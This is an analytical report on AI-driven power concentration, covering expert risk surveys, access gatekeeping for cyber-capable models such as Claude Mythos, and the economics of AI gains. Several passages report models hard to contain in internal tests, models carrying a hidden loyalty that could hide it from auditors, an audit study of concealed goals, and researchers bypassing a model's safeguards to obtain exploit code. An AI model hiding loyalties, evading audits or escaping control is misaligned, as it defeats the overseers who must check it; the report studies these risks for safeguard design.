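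For "power centralization", the average chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 was 18% if companies and governments carried on as they were, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 25%. If they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, it was 11%. Competition between developers started at about 17% but fell to 7%, so the experts seem to think that concentrated power is harder to fix. One called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations developing AI are often also best placed to benefit from it. (The study didn't specify what the efforts would be, so different experts may have imagined different ones.)

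The 18% applies to a broad category that included unfair distribution of benefits and growing inequality, so it isn't a forecast of coups. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, a collapse of democracy around the world, or financial losses above $100 billion, which is less than half of what Alphabet plans to spend on infrastructure this year. An expert who expected AI companies to overcharge their customers could have given a high figure without expecting anyone to seize power. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of catastrophe may not be equally bad, and that their percentages are expert beliefs, not measured frequencies.

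The study does show that people well beyond Forethought worry about concentrated power. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

They also said that developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, should have the main responsibility for dealing with most of the 24 risks. This makes sense for fraud or faulty products, but for a seizure of power it means relying on the organisations most likely to carry it out.

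### Models that stay inside the company

A company could end up with exclusive access to a powerful model without anyone planning a coup, simply because the model seemed too unsafe to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. For instance, an unreleased research version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and said that many employees no longer thought the companies could release them safely.

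Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even when this cost it money.

Keeping a dangerous model away from the public may well be the right decision, but it leaves the company's managers with AI that nobody else can use, test or defend against. The public would also struggle to tell an honest safety decision from an excuse, because the evidence would be inside the company. Mills doesn't report that anyone at either company wants to seize power, and a model that escapes its developers' control would be a poor tool for doing so. The danger would be greatest if a company made its models obedient but still kept them to itself.

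Some people see a compromise in keeping the strongest models inside the top companies and giving outsiders products built with them for business, science or mathematics. A hospital might then get a new medicine without getting the AI that designed it. This could spread many of the benefits safely, but it would not help a court or parliament that needed equally strong AI to check what the company was doing.

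The public knows about the debates in Mills's article because employees told a reporter. AI could remove that check. If AI did most of the research, far fewer people would be in a position to speak up, and a company could train its AI never to talk to journalists.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

*Paths to extreme power concentration* puts most of the risk on heads of government, but most of the proposed safeguards restrain companies.

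Cotra wants developers to train AI to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train it to do otherwise. AI like this could refuse an illegal order, as the South Korean commander did. Anthropic has adopted part of the idea. In the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, it asks Claude not to help any group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

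People also decide whether to join a plot more independently than copies of one AI model do. If a plot needs 100 people and each independently has a 95% chance of going along, the chance that all 100 agree is only 0.6%. If the plotters instead use 100 copies of one model with the same 95% chance, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so the plot has about a 95% chance of getting its workforce. Real people influence one another, so the true difference is smaller. Training AI to obey the law therefore has to work almost perfectly to replace the protection that comes from needing many people to cooperate.

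A harder problem is that laws can be bad. In a dictatorship, AI that obeyed the law would obey the dictator. An elected government could change the law before giving the order, or use existing emergency powers. Developers could tell their AI to consider whether an order is legitimate as well as legal, but then the developers would be deciding what counts as legitimate, and a government might treat a refusal as disloyalty. AI also has only the information people give it, so someone could trick it with a forged court order. Even so, training AI to refuse flagrantly illegal orders is probably the most valuable safeguard available, because it would restrain a president as well as a company, and would have stopped a plan like Yoon's.

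Somebody has to check that developers have really trained their AI this way. Cotra says both of her proposals need a third party to verify them. An auditor could examine a model's training data and records, test its behaviour and look inside it for signs of a hidden loyalty.

There is some evidence that audits can find a model's hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and then challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only use the model as a customer would, without seeing its parameters or training data. This suggests that auditors need full access, which companies are reluctant to give. An audit also goes out of date as soon as someone retrains the model. And if auditors rely on help from the company's own AI, a model with a secret loyalty could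 hide it from them.

Audits are of little use if nobody can act on the results, and the current American arrangement is weak in this respect. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the leading companies as creating a national structure to govern themselves. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the accord they signed with President Trump in September leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. A board may catch a rogue employee, but it is less likely to expose a chief executive it appointed, and it has no authority over a president.

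According to Qureshi, Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI, and thinks societies can draw on centuries of thinking about checks and balances. If only the president had strong AI, legislators and judges might not be able to follow what the government was doing, let alone challenge it in time. If they had their own AI, a legislative committee could read every contract an agency had signed, and a court could investigate whether officials had followed its orders. This is one of the few proposals aimed directly at heads of government.

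Its weakness is that knowing about an abuse doesn't stop it. Courts and parliaments have always depended on other people to enforce their decisions, and the South Korean vote succeeded because the soldiers didn't prevent it. If the president commanded an obedient robot army, a judge with excellent AI would understand the situation better but still couldn't enforce a ruling. The branches might also all use the same model, in which case one hidden loyalty in it would compromise all of them. Using models from different developers would reduce that risk.

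Cotra also proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. A company would then find it much harder to build a secret advantage, because its customers, competitors and government could all use its best AI to protect themselves. She prefers this to trying to keep several companies at the same level, which would be hard to arrange and would leave each of them less time for safety work.

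One objection to the rule is that some models may be too dangerous to sell. If the employees in Mills's article are right, the rule would force their companies either to release AI they can't control or to stop using it themselves. Stopping might be better, and it would remove the temptation to quietly use a dangerous model for research. But a company might release the model instead, and then anyone looking for help with a biological weapon could buy access. Selling only to vetted buyers, including other branches of government and independent testers, would be safer, though someone would have to choose the buyers.

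The rule also wouldn't give buyers equal power. A company could sell its best model to everyone and still use most of its chips to run copies for itself. It might set a price that few could afford, or keep an unrestricted version for its own staff and sell one that refuses many requests. To work well, the rule would probably have to cover prices, versions and the share of compute a company can keep. Enforcing it would then require a regulator with a lot of expertise.

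Companies can also restrain themselves through their structure. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. The idea is that directors who don't owe their seats to investors will be more willing to put the public first, and could dismiss a chief executive who abused the company's power. But when Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The Trust also has no power over a government that takes control of the company or its models.

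In November 2023, the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it needed employees as a president needs soldiers. A company that did most of its work with AI wouldn't face that threat, so its board would be stronger if the AI obeyed the board, and almost powerless if the AI obeyed the chief executive.

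## Who is picked as trusted, and by whom

Several safeguards against a seizure of power would give strong AI to vetted buyers, outside testers or other branches of government, and someone has to choose these recipients. The favoured-group argument requires a similar choice on a much larger scale. It assumes that someone can identify a trustworthy group on grounds that outsiders can check and that don't change from month to month. That assumption was tested in practice in 2026, when first Anthropic and then the US government decided who could use Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

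### Anthropic's first list

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners that would use the model to secure their own systems. They included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

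Anthropic restricted access because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anyone else with the model could have found these flaws, so Anthropic wanted the people who maintain the software to use it first. Willison, an independent developer, wrote the same day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary.

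Choosing partners this way was reasonable in a hurry, because when Microsoft repairs Windows, it protects hundreds of millions of people who will never use Mythos. But all 11 partners were American, and two of them, Amazon and Google, also rent Anthropic most of its compute. Open-source maintainers could apply, while most others had to wait for an invitation. Anthropic seems to have known that this arrangement couldn't last, because it suggested that an independent body might be the best home for such work in the medium term.

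Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements and maintained software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such organisations protects many people with few participants, but it favours large suppliers. An electricity company serving a country of ten million people could fail completely and affect far fewer than 100 million.

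Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that named 14 of the countries. Eight were in western Europe, and the others were Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. None was in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East.

Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools of this kind. The enlarged list included roughly 200, which is one in a thousand if the total is 200,000, and nearly everyone left out had done nothing to earn distrust.

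### Washington takes over the list

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic.

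Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the trusted partners. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same code. If so, the order kept foreigners away from something they could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this. But the government never published the order, as the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out, so outsiders have little evidence to weigh against Anthropic's claim. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said it hadn't received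 detailed written support for the government's position either.

A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objects that the order sorted people by nationality instead of by threat. The order shut out a French or British engineer protecting a power grid but did nothing about an American cybercriminal. The Commerce Department may have used nationality because the power it had available, export law, is about foreigners. A better reason to prefer one's own citizens is that a government can more easily investigate and prosecute them. Neither reason makes nationality a good guide to who would misuse a model.

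Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* names the network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, both American, and says it was unclear how Anthropic was deciding who could keep access.

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). These were more than 100 American companies and institutions. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the administration hadn't said how it would vet them or on what grounds. Anthropic had described its own criteria, but only loosely.

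The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 stayed with the approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding others. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access for testing, dedicated staff and a share of its compute. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access whenever it chooses.

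### GPT-5.6 and an unpublished framework

OpenAI was next. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. According to Quartz (2026), there were 20 initial partners, and the government approved access one customer at a time. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that in practice OpenAI sent names to officials, who gave feedback.

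OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) accepted the limits but argued that they shouldn't become the long-term default, because they kept the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad. Sam Altman had no objection to extensive safety testing, but wrote that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". The public got the model on 9 July.

A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointing to a 2 June executive order that rules out mandatory licensing. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order.

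By mid-July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, was describing a more permanent arrangement. A person familiar with the plans said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future limited releases. The White House denied this too.

The administration finished a framework for testing new models in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The framework does not apply to open models once their developers have released them.

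Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies saw the framework's text early, but open-source developers mostly didn't. In October, Conner (2026) still could not say in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the same administration, says much the same in Roytburg and Nolan's piece, where he argues that licensing had arrived informally, with "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power".

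It makes sense for the government to keep its exact test questions secret, because a developer who saw them could train a model to pass. But publishing the rules for who qualifies for access, or how a rejected company can appeal, wouldn't help an attacker.

In October, Anthropic made its own process more open by replacing invitations with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Anthropic still judges the applications, and the independent body it suggested in April hasn't taken over that job.

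### How one European agency fared

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, helps governments and companies across Europe deal with cyberattacks. Its aims and staff were much the same in September as in April, so its progress is a fair test of whether the grounds for trust stayed the same.

| When in 2026 | Who decided | ENISA's position |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Not among the first partners |
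| Late May to early June | Anthropic | Offered access, with terms still to agree |
| 12 June | US Commerce Department | Barred, along with all foreigners |
| Later in June | Anthropic, under the US order | Told that it would not get access |
| 26 June | US Commerce Department | Still out, because only US bodies were approved |
| 30 June | US Commerce Department | No longer barred, but still waiting |
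| September | Anthropic | Testing Mythos 5, without the newer Mythos 5.1 |

Washington caused only part of the delay. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* shows that the two sides were still working out how to keep the model secure in Europe before the order arrived. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes months of wrangling over the nature and scope of access. The export controls lasted 18 days, less than a fifth of the wait, though after they ended Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American organisations.

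Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, but an insider told Techzine that it, too, hadn't received the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Allies can't plan their defences around access to these models if they have to ask again for each new one.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon had already decided that it couldn't trust Anthropic by the time the Commerce Department was deciding which customers the company could have. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the armed forces wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused to accept any such limits from a supplier. After talks broke down, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. No American company had received that label before, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest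 U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 5 June, a presidential directive went further, ordering agencies to end contracts with any AI company that restricts how the government uses its technology.

The government has a serious argument against letting a supplier veto particular military uses. Voters can remove a president and courts can stop an illegal operation, but nobody elected Anthropic, so a veto would give it public power without a public mandate. Commanders also need to know that their software will keep working.

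Anthropic can answer that the law has fallen behind what AI makes possible, especially in surveillance, and that its engineers know better than any general where the model fails. A company is usually free to decide what it will sell, and on that view the Pentagon could simply have bought from someone else. A supply-chain designation does more than end a contract, because it can also keep the company's products out of other contractors' defence work.

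In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, published in November by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

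The majority's reason alone would apply to every company that trains and updates a model for the armed forces, since they can all influence what they build. This resembles Ajeya Cotra's worry that an army could come to depend on AI that its maker controls. But a government that takes this risk seriously should want outside auditors for all its suppliers, because labeling the one that openly asked for limits does nothing about a company that agrees to everything and hides its influence.

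Other parts of the government continued to rely on Anthropic. Its engineers reportedly helped the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries, and the defence secretary had earlier threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company. The government could depend on Anthropic and still distrust it, since a supplier's unreliability matters most when nobody else has the product. "Trusted" also meant something different in each office, with the Commerce Department asking whether Anthropic's customers would misuse a model and the Pentagon asking whether Anthropic would obey.

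### What the excluded governments want

The European Commission first responded to the June order by saying that such measures must not discriminate against partners, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. French politicians were more critical. Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister, said that "the AI wars have started", and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony of the United States. The Commission still has some options. It had access to another cyber model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and it is building a secure platform for testing advanced models, due by the end of the year.

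In the same month, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals. They were partners in supplying the hardware for AI but were denied access to the best models that ran on it.

Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process", so that countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Sharaf did not object to a list of trusted partners, but was asking to help write it. Most American allies took the same position.

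Foreign governments also have alternatives to American AI. Brookings argues that the order badly undermined the administration's own strategy of getting the world to adopt American AI, because it gave those governments a sound reason to want their own. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to work with American companies where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would gain from that, but a prudent customer would do the same after a supplier's government had switched off the product once.

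China objects to the list itself. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back, and supports discussions within the United Nations about an international AI institution. In July 2025 China added a *Global AI Governance Action Plan* and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai.

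These texts suit China very well. It is the main target of American export controls, and the texts' wording on social systems would rule out the condition against AI-powered repression that Amodei wants his coalition to impose. China's government is also selective about AI services at home. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and those that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment.

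The objection to self-appointed clubs doesn't depend on who makes it, though, and governments with very different interests share it. In a July 2025 statement on AI, the leaders of the BRICS countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for global governance centred on the United Nations and rules that meet the needs of the Global South. The UAE is also a BRICS member, so it has backed a forum open to all countries while asking to join the American one.

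Poorer countries got some benefit from Glasswing, since a bank in Kenya is safer when Microsoft repairs Windows. But the bank couldn't use Mythos to check software it had written itself, and it may not have the staff to install many repairs quickly. BRICS leaders and China both ask for help with skills and equipment as well as for votes, and the help might matter more to a bank like this.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first meeting in July 2026, is the obvious place for these complaints because every UN member can attend. The General Assembly created it in 2025 to discuss non-military AI. Its meetings produce summaries by the co-chairs, not binding decisions, so it couldn't give anyone access to a frontier model or overrule the Commerce Department. Chatham House, writing the week before the meeting, saw more value in the scientific report to be presented there,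 and wanted the UN to use it to build evidence that all countries trust. Foreign governments needed such evidence in June, when they had no independent way to tell whether Anthropic or the Commerce Department was right about the danger of Fable 5.

The United States is unlikely to let the UN do much more. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the US totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

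### What the gate achieved

These complaints don't show that Anthropic should have given Mythos to everyone in April. If it had, attackers would have started searching for flaws on the same day as defenders, and could have used what they found without having to repair anything first. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. By June many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write the repairs, but a repair protects people only once they install it.

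The head start was also shorter than Anthropic had hoped. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. On 26 June, 80 days after Glasswing began, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. CNBC described it as having largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in general performance, though that may not include hacking. From then on, Anthropic's list could protect people only if other developers kept lists of their own.

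Restricting access in this way is therefore worthwhile for a few months, provided that the people who have access use the time. Restricting access to Mythos in April probably did more good than restricting access to Fable 5 in June, because Fable 5 already had safeguards and, if Anthropic is right, weaker models could do what had alarmed the government. Neither restriction slowed the development of the next model.

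### This administration, or any gatekeeper?

Much of what went wrong was particular to the Trump administration. It ruled out mandatory licensing on 2 June, then ten days later took a step with much the same effect. It kept both the order and the later framework secret and offered no appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". A more careful government could have published its criteria, given its reasons, set a deadline and warned its allies, as regulators of medicines and aircraft routinely do.

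The feud with the Pentagon also made people suspect revenge. That is hard to rule out, but several facts count against it as the main motive. Amazon's report gave officials a real reason to worry, they lifted the controls after 18 days, and they put similar pressure on OpenAI, which had no such feud. Published rules would have made it much easier for the government to show that it was acting in good faith.

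Any gatekeeper would also be likely to admit more people who misuse the model as the list gets longer. If one applicant in a thousand would misuse it and checks catch 95% of these, the chance of letting in even one from 200 applicants is about 1%. With 200,000 applicants, about ten would get through. So a list short enough to be safe leaves out almost everyone with a good reason to be on it, and the gatekeeper has to choose by rough signs of merit such as size, reputation or nationality.

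Those signs tend to favour whoever the gatekeeper already knows. Anthropic chose only American launch partners two months before any official told it to. A European company or an international body would have known different organisations and probably picked different partners, but it would have been no more neutral.

Gatekeepers can also change. Mythos had one gatekeeper in April and another in June, and the second, the American government, will have a new president by 2029. A country that joins a coalition because it trusts the current American government is also relying on every later one, which will have the same power to cut it off.

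Even so, choosing who could use Mythos was an unusually easy case. The purpose was narrow, the need was urgent, and Anthropic could withdraw access from a partner who turned out to be dishonest. A group with a decisive lead in advanced AI would be much harder to remove if choosing it was a mistake.

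## Does controlling AI mean deciding who benefits?

A bank in Kenya can benefit from repairs made with Claude Mythos without being allowed to use the model. The claim that whoever controls advanced AI will decide who benefits doesn't fit this case well. The controller decides who may use the AI, and sometimes at what price, but other people in markets, workplaces and governments then make many of the decisions about who gains from it.

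### Four routes and a worked example

Gains from AI can reach people in four ways. Services can become cheaper or better. Wages can rise, if AI makes workers more productive and employers compete to hire them. Profits can go to shareholders, including founders, employees and pension funds. Governments can tax any of these gains and spend the money. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, adds that higher output per worker can lead to shorter hours or fewer jobs, depending on competition, ownership, taxation and collective bargaining.

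Suppose an AI service is worth $100 a month to a user and costs $5 to supply. If several companies sell close substitutes, they will push the price down towards cost, say to $6. A monopolist might charge $60. It wouldn't charge the full $100, because many other customers value the service less and would stop buying. (If customers' valuations range evenly from nothing to $115, $60 is the most profitable single price.)

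| | Price | User keeps | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $6 | $94 | $1 |
| Monopoly | $60 | $40 | $55 |

Even at the monopolist's price, this user gains $40 of value. But about half of the people who would buy at $6 would not buy at $60, so they get no benefit.

Even a few competitors can lower the price a lot. In a standard model where each firm chooses how much to supply, the price in this example falls to about $42 with two firms, $23 with five, $15 with ten and $9 with 25. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses the same kind of model and finds that most of the change happens between one firm and a handful.

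The paper also points out that a concentrated market produces larger profits, which make sharing the gains easier to fund. A 25% tax on profits would collect $13.75 from the monopolist's sale and 25 cents from the competitive one. The comparison leaves out consumers, innovation and workers' bargaining power, so it isn't an argument for monopoly.

Now suppose that AI also takes the user's job. The user is a translator who earns $3,000 a month and could earn $2,000 in the best alternative job. AI can do the translating for $200 a month. Competing AI companies would charge the employer about $210 for it, while a monopolist might charge $2,500. Including the original $100 service, the monthly gains and losses are:

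| | Translator | Employer | AI company or companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | −$906 | +$2,790 | +$11 |
| Monopoly | −$960 | +$500 | +$2,355 |

The translator loses about the same amount in both cases, because the $1,000 pay cut matters far more than the price of AI. If there were no other job, the translator would lose about $2,900. The price mostly determines how the employer and the AI company divide the savings. If employers also compete hard with one another, translations become cheaper and most of the $2,790 goes to their buyers.

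The economist Justin Wolfers, quoted in Aussienomics' *The most important conversation in economics we risk getting wrong*, similarly argues that if competition drives the price of AI down to its cost, the companies that make it won't get rich. He says the gains will instead go to "either you or your boss", and that policy will do a lot to determine which.

Translators could also gain. If AI let each of them do twice as much work, and halving the price more than doubled demand for translations, employers would need more translators. That would depend little on who owned the AI.

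### How much innovators usually keep

Some of the best evidence against the benefit claim comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who studied how much of the value of new technology went to the firms that introduced it. His study covered American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. An innovator that finds a cheaper method, and can stop rivals from copying it, will keep its prices up and earn higher profits. If rivals copy the method at once, prices fall by the whole saving. Nordhaus could therefore estimate the innovators' share by comparing productivity growth with changes in prices and profits.

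Innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They kept about 7% of the savings at first, but Nordhaus judged that this extra profit shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up.

An innovator who gets 7% of the savings in the first year ends up with 2.2% of their total value, because the innovator's share falls every year. Suppose an innovation saves society $1 a year forever, and people discount the future at 9% a year. The savings are then worth about $11 today. The innovator gets 7 cents in the first year and a fifth less each year after that, which is worth about 24 cents today.

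In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) also made estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators captured a tiny fraction of the value. The "fallacy" is to expect a fortune from learning to make gold cheaply, when cheap gold would no longer be worth much.

Nordhaus also gave an example from the technology boom of 1995 to 2000, when shares in "new economy" companies rose in value by about $6 trillion. On plausible assumptions about how fast those companies were improving, that rise made sense only if they could keep about 90% of the value they created. Investors who pay very high prices for AI companies today may also be overestimating how much value those companies can keep, unless AI is much harder to copy than most inventions.

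The 2.2% figure has limits. It is an average that includes many small improvements anyone could copy, and a patented drug might earn its maker far more. The other 98% didn't spread evenly, since much of it went to customers who could afford the new products. Nearly every business in those decades also needed workers, who could share in the gains through their wages. And if AI added $10 trillion a year to world output, even 2.2% of that would be $220 billion, enough to buy a great deal of political influence.

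### Falling prices

AI companies have so far cut their prices quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They base this on the cheapest way to get particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

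Falling costs alone would not necessarily produce such large price cuts. In the example above, a monopolist whose costs fell from $5 to 50 cents would lower its price only from $60 to $57.75, though it might cut the price by more with other kinds of customers. Competition is a likelier explanation, and the timing supports this. Prices fall fastest, 75-fold a year, just after a company reaches a new level of performance, but two years later they fall less than fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before rivals catch up.

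Nils Lehr, an economist, asked in the comments how they had accounted for AI companies' losses. If investors are subsidising users, some of the price cuts could later be reversed. Another reader pointed out that finished work requires people to check it, which doesn't get cheaper nearly as fast. Customers also tend to move to stronger models, so they may not spend less. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, even as the price of any given level of performance fell. These are good reasons not to treat the 13-fold figure as the literal gain to users, but none of them is evidence that developers can keep charging high prices for old abilities.

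### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could, such as the supply of piped water. Some legal scholars and economists think AI may be one, because a frontier model costs a lot to train but very little to run for each extra customer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a 2024 RAND study that found the market for these models has some features of a natural monopoly. More users might also supply more data, which would improve the model and attract still more users.

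Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, disagree. They argue mainly that training the best model in the world is very expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek released a better model that cost just over $5 million to train, excluding the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halves every eight months, so the first company couldn't keep its prices high for long.

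They also think that training costs are modest relative to the market. They roughly estimate that a company could spend $1 billion on training and $5 billion on running its models, and take in more than $10 billion. User data matters less than it used to, because developers now improve models largely by training them on problems whose answers software can check. Customers also like different things about different models, so one company is unlikely to serve everyone.

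Goldstein and Salib imagine a 2045 in which the four leading AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about the same as a grocery shop's. Each makes a profit of $100 billion in a world economy of $672 trillion. Although the companies are immensely important, their combined profits are less than 0.1% of world income.

The 1% margin is an assumption, though, in a scenario offered only as one possibility. The argument is persuasive for old models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a home computer were a year or less behind the frontier. But a company that is always first with new abilities can keep charging extra for the latest ones, even if each advantage is brief. That would help explain why open models get about a fifth of business usage but only 4%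 of the spending.

Fast followers also can't learn from a model that its developer keeps for internal use. As costs grow, fewer companies could be able to compete at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Bottlenecks and prices

Competition between developers may not help users much if all the developers depend on the same supplier. If only one company made the chips for the $100 service, it could raise its prices until even competing developers had to charge users $60, and most of the $55 profit would go to the chip-maker. Goldstein and Salib accept that a company elsewhere in the supply chain might capture the gains this way, and they consider the markets for chips and cloud computing more concentrated than the market for models.

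Distribution can have a similar effect. Marciniak describes how a customer who has adapted data, security and staff training to one company's cloud and office software may find it expensive to leave. If switching would cost the customer $30 in time and trouble, the current supplier can charge almost $36 when a rival charges $6. Having a dozen models on the market doesn't help a customer who can't easily switch.

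A company with this kind of power partly decides who benefits, and it might not aim only to maximise profit. *The Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) works out what an AI company with social aims should charge. If the company cares about people's overall welfare, it should price closer to cost, because the efficiency gains from cheap AI outweigh the harm from inequality. If it cares most about keeping the labour market stable, it should at first charge even more than a profit-seeking monopolist would, to slow the replacement of workers. A company in a competitive market couldn't charge that much, because employers would buy from someone else.

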